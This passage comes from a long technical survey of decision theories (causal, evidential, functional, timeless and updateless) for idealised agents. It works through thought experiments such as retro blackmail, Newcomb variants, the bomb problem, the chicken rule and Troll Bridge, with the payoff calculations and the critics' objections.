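One remedy is *policy selection*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Instead of waiting to see the virus and then choosing the best act, the agent compares whole policies from the standpoint it had before it saw anything:

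| Policy | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the virus appears | Deploys the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse if the virus appears | Nothing | $0 |

The agent adopts the second policy and follows it whatever it sees. A causal agent would have committed to this policy in advance, so policy selection gives the agent the same benefit without a separate commitment. Policy selection works here because the policy affects what the researcher finds in the code.

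In *retro blackmail*, it doesn't. The researcher gets a copy of the agent's original code before the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. After that chance has passed, she decides whether to deploy the virus by working out from the original code whether the agent took it.

Let p be the agent's probability that she deploys the virus. The rewriting happens in the agent's current code, so it doesn't affect what she reads in the old copy, and p stays fixed. In millions of dollars:

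EU(do(keep the code and pay)) = −100p

EU(do(rewrite and refuse)) = −150p

The agent keeps its code. The researcher foresees this, deploys the virus and collects $100 million. Choosing a policy gives the same two figures, because that choice can't affect the old copy either. If the original code had led the agent to rewrite itself, the researcher would have foreseen that instead, and the agent would have lost nothing.

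The agent may even pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the researcher will deploy the virus, it treats an offer to install the refusal as a $50 million loss. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the installation. Rewriting itself before the researcher has the code doesn't help either if she will obtain an archived copy of the original, because no later version of the agent can change that copy.

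A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still say that, once the virus is out, paying is the best act available. She can add that an engineer who follows CDT would have built the agent to refuse from the start, since the engineer's work causally affects everything the researcher reads. But she can't say that a causal agent will repair itself whenever its way of choosing leads to losses, because this agent has the chance to do so, foresees exactly what will happen, and declines.

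How often this would happen depends on who has old copies of the agent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a post from July 2026, argues that humans face almost no risk from it, because nobody has been modelling their earlier selves accurately enough. Programs are more exposed, because anyone who kept an early version can run it.

### Charges against the critics

Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent refuse to pay a blackmailer even after receiving the threat. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), finds this insane. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer will keep it quiet. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, and you will never be in this position again. FDT advises against paying, because people who don't pay are rarely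 blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose not to be.

FDT sometimes recommends paying a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider one who demands $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of damage if she isn't paid. Agents who would pay always receive the demand and lose $1,000. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of agents who would refuse, those agents lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. If her error rate rises above 0.1%, their average loss exceeds $1,000, so FDT recommends paying.

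Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, but he disputes that FDT agents do better. He argues that among people who face a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the occasions when nobody blackmailed them.

Schwarz also gives an example where he thinks FDT agents do worse even on a broad count. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he is miserable, while a follower of CDT in the same position is not. A commenter objected that the story can't be consistent if every generation decides in exactly the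 same way. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the match between father and son is only probable, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there. A defender of FDT could still ask whether the count should include the sons who were never born.

Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than how they choose. In his version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two silent prisoners serve one year each, two who confess serve five each, and if only one confesses, she goes free while the other serves ten. Suppose each prisoner cares about her twin's years in prison as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, they serve 2 years in total if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, they serve 10 either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a causal agent stays silent. Similarly, a causal agent who is too proud to give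 in to blackmail won't attract much of it. This is a sensible way to build agents for a world in which most predictors are neighbours and business partners. But it gives the agent a different problem to solve, and Schwarz agrees that his considerate agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly. Suppose some physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the box. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose the money arrives because someone looks at the process and forecasts the choice. As this observer becomes more sophisticated, FDT's advice must at some point switch to taking one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Part of this is harmless, because any theory's advice changes at some threshold. For the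 predictor that ran a robot's code one time in five and otherwise went by the colour of its casing, the value of outputting 5 rises smoothly with the share of cases in which it runs the code, and the best choice changes at 25%. The objection has more force when nobody can say whether a crude observer is responding to the agent's reasoning at all.

### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection concerns two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, she put nothing there. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). She left a note saying she had predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will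 never meet another predictor.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left because, if the agent's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done the same and there would be no bomb. FDT therefore violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

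The comparison between Left and Right changes once the agent reads the note. Let V be the value of her life in dollars. Before she reads the note, a policy of taking Left costs V/10²⁴ on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $100, so Left is better unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶. After she reads it, Left costs V and Right costs $100.

Abram Demski, replying under MacAskill's post, defended the calculation made in advance. He argued that a decision problem should come with a reliable procedure for putting agents into it, and that agents should be judged by how they fare under the whole procedure. In the bomb problem, people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by earlier probabilities, arguing that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should obviously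 eat the hummus. Demski answered that the best policy in advance was "eat whichever you turn out to like", which gives her the hummus. Judging by earlier probabilities and judging by current ones give different answers only when the agent's response to an observation affects how likely she is to make that observation.

Other defenders question whether the agent knows that the bomb is there. They argue that if the predictor's simulation saw the same note, an agent reading it can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, replies that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows she is the person. A reader on LessWrong answered that if she can tell the difference and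 acts on it, the simulation no longer reliably predicts what she will do.

MacAskill's wording doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb and no note, an agent could take Left in the simulation and Right in reality, and even an agent that selects policies would pay the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* specifies that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

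*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) compares the case to ransomware. A criminal attacks only companies that he expects to pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. He almost always leaves a company alone if it has a firm policy of refusing, but if he misjudges it and attacks, the company suffers a large loss. The post concludes that critics judge the one bad outcome while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't determine which of them is correct. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests calling the evaluation of policies "commitment theory". Taking the bomb would then be an irrational act that follows from a commitment worth making.

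On that way of dividing things up, a causal decision theorist has less to feel superior about. The following table shows what CDT recommends in four of the cases, first to the agent on the spot and then to an engineer who writes the code before any predictor has seen it:

| | CDT's advice to the agent | CDT's advice to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for returning 5 | Take the $10 | Return 5 |
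| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Retro blackmail | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb | Take Right | Take Left |

An engineer who expects her program to meet the bomb predictor, and values its survival at less than $10²⁶, will build a program that takes the bomb. Under MacAskill's Global CDT, she is right to build that program, even though taking the bomb is the wrong act. So the case gives us reason to doubt that the best program to install always performs the best act, but no reason to think that CDT leads to more sensible agents than FDT. That doubt counts against FDT only if FDT is a theory of acts.

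The one-boxers' favourite argument, that one-boxers are richer on average, is also open to challenge. If average wealth counts in favour of one-boxing, then the $100 that nearly every Left-taker saves should count in favour of taking Left. Anyone who refuses to take the bomb because it is plainly there has accepted the kind of reasoning that two-boxers use. Evidential decision theorists appeal to average wealth and also refuse the bomb, but they can reply that their agent knows about the bomb and doesn't know what is in Newcomb's opaque box.

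### Whether a problem is fair

No theory does best in every possible problem, because someone can always punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet and would do well if a predictor paid its followers and fined everyone else. They therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair, since how or why an agent takes one box doesn't affect the payoff. The bonus example is also fair, because Bonus pays any program that returns 5, regardless of how it arrives at that answer.

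Bentham's Bulldog counters with a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which makes the two-boxers rich. Yudkowsky and Soares had already ruled out such cases because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this exclusion is arbitrary, since Newcomb's problem also makes an agent's money depend on its verdict in a decision problem.

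Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a harder case, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, and agents who follow other theories may win. The definition seems to count this problem as fair, because the punishment depends only on what the agent does in it, but the problem obviously singles out one theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of a causal agent, but they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

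Schwarz thinks the problem is the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. FDT does best only if "depends" is read in FDT's sense. MacAskill makes the same complaint about "getting the most utility", since a two-boxer also maximises expected utility as she calculates it.

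Schwarz instead proposes comparing the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. An agent that pays the blackmailer then gets credit for avoiding ruin, even though its willingness to pay attracted the blackmailer. By this measure, selfish causal agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove it is the right measure.

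## Third attempt, first form: forcing the program's output

The best-known replacement for CDT keeps the causal graph and the intervention but changes which variable the agent forces. The agent imagines its program returning a different answer, rather than its arm moving to a bill.

### Where to cut the graph

Anna Salamon's 2009 post *Decision theory* compares three variables that an agent could force: its physical act, the circuitry between its senses and its actions, and the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs.

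An agent that forces its act is a causal decision theorist. One that forces its circuitry takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scanned that circuitry. Salamon distinguishes forcing the circuitry from forcing the output with a Prisoner's Dilemma against Clippy, an AI that wants only paperclips. Clippy can't scan the agent, but the agent thinks Clippy probably runs the same algorithm.

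| Variable the agent forces | Newcomb's problem, after a scan | Clippy, without a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Physical act | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Circuitry | Take one box | Defect |
| Output of the algorithm | Take one box | Cooperate |

Forcing the agent's circuitry doesn't affect Clippy's move, but forcing the program's output changes both the agent's move and Clippy's. In a graph containing all three variables, the arrows run from the output to the circuitry and then to the act, so each row of the table forces a variable one step further upstream than the row before.

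### Timeless decision theory and Spohn's version

The third option comes from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which adds nodes to the causal graph for the results of computations and treats the agent's decision as one of these results.

There is a reason to add such nodes even when nobody is making a decision. As *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains, a causal graph is complete only if the uncertainty left at each variable, once we know its direct causes, is unrelated to the uncertainty left at the others. A graph containing only physical facts fails this condition for the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Suppose we know exactly how each calculator works and that both are adding 6288 and 1048, but we haven't done the sum. We don't know what either will display, but we know they will display the same number. A node for the answer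 to the sum, with an arrow to each display, explains the match. In the same way, a node for the agent's output explains why an accurate forecast matches what the agent's arm does.

The post also explains why the agent should intervene on this node instead of drawing inferences from it. Drescher's agent always chooses the best act it knows of, and from this it inferred that an act worth 6 must be worth at least 7. Surgery on the graph deletes the equation that normally determines the choice, so the agent can no longer make this inference.

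Drescher's later post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes the original definition, under which the choice controls the result of the agent's computation, every instance of that computation, and every instance of any other computation that depends on it. The last part turned out to be the hardest to make precise.

Soares and Fallenstein credit Wolfgang Spohn with discovering the idea independently. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He uses "reflexive" models, which include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause an act. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis on a related proposal, describes how this works in Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision has its own node, which is a common cause of her act and the forecast.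 Spohn removes this node and draws an arrow from the act to the forecast in its place. Forcing the act now changes the forecast, so the agent takes one box. Spohn says the arrow, which looks like backward causation, only stands in for the common cause he removed. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.

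Spohn's common cause is a state of the agent's mind, so there must be some physical route from it to the forecast. Yudkowsky's common cause is a mathematical fact, so it can explain why two machines match even if they have never had any contact.

### The two formulas

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to timeless decision theory. Write x for what the agent has observed. In the notation used for the two bills, Yudkowsky and Soares define the theories as follows:

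CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a), x) × V(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(output on x = a)) × V(o)

The "output" in the second formula is the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out, so the agent's model has to contain a variable for the result of using that model. This is harmless for the same reason that a program can contain its own text. The agent needs a name for the result but doesn't need to know it in advance.

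The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. A causal agent updates its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent has a separate output variable for each observation it might make and uses x to select which one to force.

This second difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is 99% accurate, puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing the million*. A CDT or EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent instead compares two outputs for the observation "full box", holding fixed that it will take the $1,000 if it sees an empty box.

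EU(do(output on full = one box)) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

EU(do(output on full = both boxes)) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

It therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. FDT takes the box with the bomb for the same reason.

### Three cases

In the plain five-and-ten problem, the graph is still

source code → output → physical act → payoff

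FDT cuts the first arrow rather than the second, which CDT cuts. When the agent forces its output to 10, the arm picks up the $10 and the payoff is $10. When it forces its output to 5, the payoff is $5. So, as with CDT, the agent takes the $10 whichever bill it expected to take.

The calculation also allows for unreliable hardware, because it keeps the arrow from the output to the act. In the earlier example, the arm's command to take the $10 works only 40% of the time. The FDT agent compares 0.4 × $10 = $4 with $5 and takes the $5, and nobody has to decide which part of the machine counts as the act.

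When the second program pays $20 to code that outputs 5, two arrows leave the output, one to the act and one to the bonus. Both now carry the change:

| | Output forced to 5 | Output forced to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A | A |
| Output of A | 5 | 10 |
| Bill the arm picks up | $5 | $10 |
| Bonus | $20 | $0 |
| Payoff | $25 | $10 |

The agent outputs 5 and gets $25. These payoffs are the diagonal entries that CDT never compares. If the second program sometimes misidentifies the output, the agent still switches to the $5 at the right accuracy, 62.5%.

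An agent that knows it will output 5, and so knows that the $20 is coming, does not conclude that it could leave with $30 by taking the $10 instead. To imagine taking the $10, it imagines its code outputting 10, and then the second program pays nothing. The agent imagines a different result for every run of that code, but it doesn't believe that its action sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same worry about Newcomb's problem in this way.

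For the identical twins, the program's single output has an arrow to each player's move. Forcing it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and forcing it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. So the agent cooperates, even though it cares only about its own payoff.

In all three cases, the imagined situation is consistent from the output onwards, because the arm does what the code returns and the forecast is right. But one column of the table assumes that A returns something it doesn't actually return. Using FDT therefore involves assuming a false mathematical statement, whereas using CDT involves assuming a physical event that won't happen.

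### One graph, two readings

The twins also raise a question about what it means to change a program's output. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, in which each ordinary variable is paired with a second variable that sets the rule it follows. For a decision, this second variable is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor makes her forecast depends on the agent's decision rule, so changing that rule changes both the act and the forecast.

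With twins, "change my decision rule" has two readings. On the physical reading, we change what one machine gets when it compiles its source code (translates it into instructions it can run). The twin's machine compiled its own copy, so the twin's rule stays the same. The two rules matched before the change because they came from the same source code. On the logical reading, we change how that source code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too. Both readings use the same variables, but only the logical one has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's.

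Distinguishing the readings shows which part of FDT does the work in each problem. "Updateless" CDT selects a policy, as FDT does, but uses the physical reading:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

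An agent can therefore take one box without logical causation if the predictor's forecast responds to the agent's rule. Only the case of the twins requires a logical intervention or the evidential approach.

Updateless EDT isn't an adequate substitute for FDT when the agent knows its own code. If the agent is certain that its rule is to take the $5, the other rule has probability zero, and conditioning on it again means dividing by zero. MacDermott and colleagues consider updateless EDT probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary probabilities and seems to differ from FDT only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion.

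### Changing the code instead of its output

Barnett tries to get FDT's results without false mathematics. The agent supposes that it had *different code*, not that its actual code returned something different. Someone could have written another program, so this supposition contains no contradiction. Barnett calls the theory policy-based causal decision theory:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × V(o)

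The policy variable is the earliest physical object that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, whether in a file or in notes on a napkin. All the arrows leading out of it are ordinary causal arrows. In the bonus example, the second program runs a copy of the original code. If the original had been different, the copy would have been too, so the agent compares $25 with $10 and outputs 5.

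Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar theory and thought it would achieve nothing. The predictor examines the agent's actual code, so imagining that the agent runs different code doesn't change the forecast, unless the agent also imagines that everyone predicting the old code expects it to behave like the new code. Barnett can reply that the change happens before anyone makes a copy, so it reaches the predictor by ordinary causation. This reply works only if the predictor or twin got its copy from the agent's original.

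Two of Barnett's examples show how much this matters. In the first, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. The policy variable is the writing on the whiteboard, which affects both machines, so they cooperate. In the second, the professor writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The students work separately and happen to produce the same algorithm. Each machine's policy variable is its own student's design, which has no effect on the other machine. With the payoffs used above, each machine defects and gets 1, although both run the same program and would each have got 2 by cooperating. FDT cooperates in both cases.

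The timing of the policy variable also matters. In Soares and Fallenstein's calculation for retro blackmail, choosing a policy didn't help, because the choice came after the researcher had copied the code. Barnett puts the policy variable at the original code, which the researcher copied. The agent then expects that choosing to refuse prevents the blackmail, and it loses nothing. Each calculation is correct for its own graph, and the disagreement is about how far back the agent's control reaches.

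Barnett has to limit what counts as part of the agent's policy. In a deterministic world, the first state of the universe also settles what the agent will do, and Barnett excludes that state only because it doesn't *implement* the agent's procedure. Barnett also admits that the smoking lesion is awkward, because it influences whether someone smokes and so could count as part of that person's policy. In general, the choice of where to draw the line looks "worryingly arbitrary".

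### Deciding what else changes

FDT gives the agent more control than Barnett's theory does, but it requires specifying what else would be different if A returned 5. This is easy for a program that runs A and doubles the result, which would return 10 instead of 20. Soares and Fallenstein raise the harder case of algorithms that never refer to A but whose results correlate with A's, such as another agent that decides using a rough model of A. They knew of no general rule for such cases.

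Logic alone doesn't provide one, because everything follows from a contradiction. Barnett objects that FDT could therefore recommend anything, and notes that this is a variant of the five-and-ten problem. The objection applies to an agent that has to work out the arrows for itself by asking what follows from "A returns 5", but not to an agent given a finished graph. That agent follows only the arrows in the graph, and none leads from "A returns 5" to "A pays a billion dollars".

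Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps more with an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will return than with one that already has the proof. A mathematician who has seen the conjecture proved usually stops asking what would follow if it were false, but an agent that knows it returns 10 still needs a value for the $5.

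The agent must also find the copies of its algorithm, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise one written in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. If the agent fails to recognise itself in the second program, it leaves out the arrow to the bonus, holds the bonus fixed and takes the $10, just as CDT does.

No simple test shows whether two programs perform the same computation. Comparing their text misses cases where the same program is written in another language. Comparing their results finds too many matches. A program consisting only of "return 10" agrees with an agent that chooses the $10, but it would still return 10 if the agent's reasoning came out differently. Comparing results on every possible input would be stricter, but no general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs always agree. A commenter on *Decision theory* made a similar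 point and suggested dropping the abstract computation altogether. We can call two plants similar by comparing them directly, without treating both as instances of an ideal plant, and the commenter thought we could relate two physical processes in the same way. The agent would still have to judge which similarities matter.

Even a perfect detector of copies wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph has two arrows into the opponent's move, one from the agent's output and one from a random variable. It gives

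EU(do(output = cooperate)) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

EU(do(output = defect)) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent cooperates. An agent that looks only for exact copies finds none, treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects. Treating the opponent as an exact copy gives the right answer here but fails if the opponent matches the agent only 70% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6, but the agent still cooperates because it expects to get 2.

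### How much the graph assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote FDT's formula with an operator that would update the agent's beliefs on the supposition that a mathematical claim is true. They didn't know how to define such an operator, so they required a graph that already specifies how changing a logical variable affects everything else. FDT distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion only by the arrows in this graph. It takes one box because there is an arrow from the program's output to the forecast, and it smokes because there is no arrow from the output to the cancer. Choosing the arrows therefore requires already having an answer to the question that divided the critics from the causal decision theorists.

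CDT also needs a graph, and Soares and Fallenstein call both theories underspecified. But there are established ways to find causal arrows. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which the experimenter finds similar agents facing the same problem, assigns each an act at random, and records what they get. The assignment has to come from outside, so that a predictor can't foresee it. For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts. Nobody can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, and Yudkowsky and Soares call learning logical dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

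The second program in the bonus example is an easy case. Its code explicitly runs A, so the agent can find the arrow by reading that code, just as it finds the payoff rule by reading U. The agent can also test the arrow by giving the second program code that returns 5 and then code that returns 10, and seeing that it pays $20 and $0 respectively. This is the experiment for updateless CDT, and it works because the second program responds to whatever code it receives.

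The test fails for the twins because, if an experimenter installs "cooperate" in one machine, the other still defects, which supports the causal decision theorist's graph. A defender of FDT has to say that this was the wrong experiment, because it changed one copy of the program and not what the program returns. The robots with coloured casings are difficult for a different reason, which is that their predictor sometimes runs the code and sometimes goes by colour. FDT correctly takes the $10 if the graph puts only the forecasts made by running the code downstream of the output, but it takes the $5 and does worse if the graph puts the forecasts based on colour there too. The formula is the same in both cases, and the predictor's record doesn't show which graph is right.

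## Third attempt, second form: keeping the agent's reasoning consistent

FDT needs a graph that already shows what depends on the program's output. An agent that searches for proofs can work out these dependencies from the code of the universe. It supposes that it takes a certain action and derives what follows, rather than forcing the action. The agents that reasoned themselves into taking the $5 used the same method, so it needs some protection against spurious proofs.

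### Looking for the best provable outcome

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy whose adoption by its program has the best result. Soares and Fallenstein turn this into an algorithm that uses Peano arithmetic as its proof system. In outline:

```
UDT(universe, agent):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst
        for each policy p
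            if arithmetic proves [agent() = p → universe() = o],
                return p
    return the first policy on the list
```

With the two bills, the algorithm starts with the best outcome, $10. It may first try to prove "if A returns 5, U returns 10". A sound system can't prove this, because if it did, the agent would return 5 and get only $5, so the statement would be false. The algorithm then tries "if A returns 10, U returns 10", proves it from the code of U, and returns 10.

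In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the best payoff is 3, which a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates. The agent can't prove that either choice leads to 3, because both players run A. The next-best payoff is 2, and the agent can prove that it gets 2 if A returns "cooperate", so it cooperates, as does its twin. By the same reasoning, when a second program pays a $20 bonus for returning 5, the agent returns 5 and ends up with $25.

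Soares and Fallenstein also apply the algorithm to retro blackmail, in which the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from a copy of its original code. The agent refuses to pay because it can prove that if its code refuses, the researcher's copy refuses too, and she never deploys the virus. The agent then loses nothing, which is the best outcome.

This agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. If the second program contains A written in another programming language, a proof about what that program returns can account for the translation. But such a proof has to exist, and determining whether it does requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a program to run. A more practical limitation is that the algorithm needs a definite outcome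 for each policy, so it can't handle an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time.

Programs that search only for proofs of limited length can also cooperate with their copies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When DupocBot plays against itself, a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that this proof exists, provided the limit is high enough. The same kind of circular argument that made an agent take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem gets both players the better payoff in this game. However, DupocBot follows a fixed rule and never compares the payoffs of its two moves.

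### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, protected a proof-searching agent in a more explicit way. His agent does the following:

1. If it can prove that it won't take some act, it takes that act.
2. Otherwise, it finds a proof of what each act pays.
3. It takes the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the *chicken rule*. Vladimir Nesov had worked it out earlier, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

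An agent with a sound proof system never has to use the rule, though the rule looks perverse. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, the rule would make it take the $10, and its proof system would have proved something false.

This also rules out the spurious proof of P, the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The code of U shows that if A returns 10, U returns 10, so P implies that A doesn't return 10. The original agent responded to a proof of P by taking the $5, which made P true, but an agent with the chicken rule would take the $10, which would make P false. The second agent can't show that a proof of P would make P true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

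Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm doesn't need a separate chicken rule because it tries the highest payoffs first. Benson-Tilsen showed that this is the only safe order.

Benson-Tilsen observes that an agent with this rule seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The obvious version is to take any act that has probability zero, but in one formal framework this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitely small value.

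The method also depends on how alike the players are. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* extends its proof to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. A comment under the post describes games between different programs as moderately difficult. The commenter sees no way to start if the players' payoffs differ too.

### Judging someone else's program

The algorithm takes a universe and an agent as inputs, so one could use it to ask what another program should have done. Soares and Fallenstein show that the answer can be wrong. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, but its code consists only of the instruction to return Low. Arithmetic easily proves that the program doesn't return Medium, and therefore also proves "if the program returns Medium, it gets 3". If the algorithm checks Medium before High, it reports that Medium would have been the best choice.

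This can also happen with two bills. Suppose a program always returns 10, and we ask the algorithm what it should have returned. The sentence "if the program returns 5, U returns 10" is provable because the program doesn't return 5, so the algorithm recommends the $5 if it checks the $5 first.

The chicken rule doesn't help here because the program under examination is hard-wired to return Low, whatever anyone proves about it. When the algorithm evaluates itself, by contrast, a proof that it won't choose Medium would make it choose Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the hard-wired program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. Still, "Medium would have paid 2" seems a perfectly good answer, and CDT gives it by forcing the act and reading off the payment.

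Accurate proofs can also leave an agent with a poor result. In a game that Slepnev devised, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and proves that 1 is the best it can do. The human gets $9 and the agent gets only $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

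Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that predictive power can be a disadvantage. A firm policy of writing 5 might have deterred the human, just as a policy of refusing deters a blackmailer who reads the agent's code. But this human relies on the theory's reputation and would have written 9 whatever the code returned, so the agent has no proof that writing 5 would change the human's number. A causal agent that knew the human's number was 9 would also write 1, so the game is no reason to prefer CDT.

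### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a more serious difficulty, which Abram Demski presents as a story about a bridge. An agent gets 0 if it stays where it is and 10 if it crosses the bridge safely. But if it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

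Almost every mathematician believes that arithmetic is consistent, so crossing should be safe. The agent searches for proofs of what each act pays and crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays more. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent must also have proved that crossing pays something better than −10, or it wouldn't have crossed.
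3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for something the agent really does, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

The agent concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it stays.

Staying is defensible, because by Gödel's theorem the agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, which is strange because crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

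In a version with probabilities, the strange reasoning leads to a bad decision. This agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is the chicken rule again, and otherwise chooses by expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion. Then it would never cross for the payoff, so if it crossed, it would be because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It never weighs a small risk against a large gain, so it gives up the 10 even if an explosion would take away only a millionth of a point. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for years and then stop when it finds the proof.

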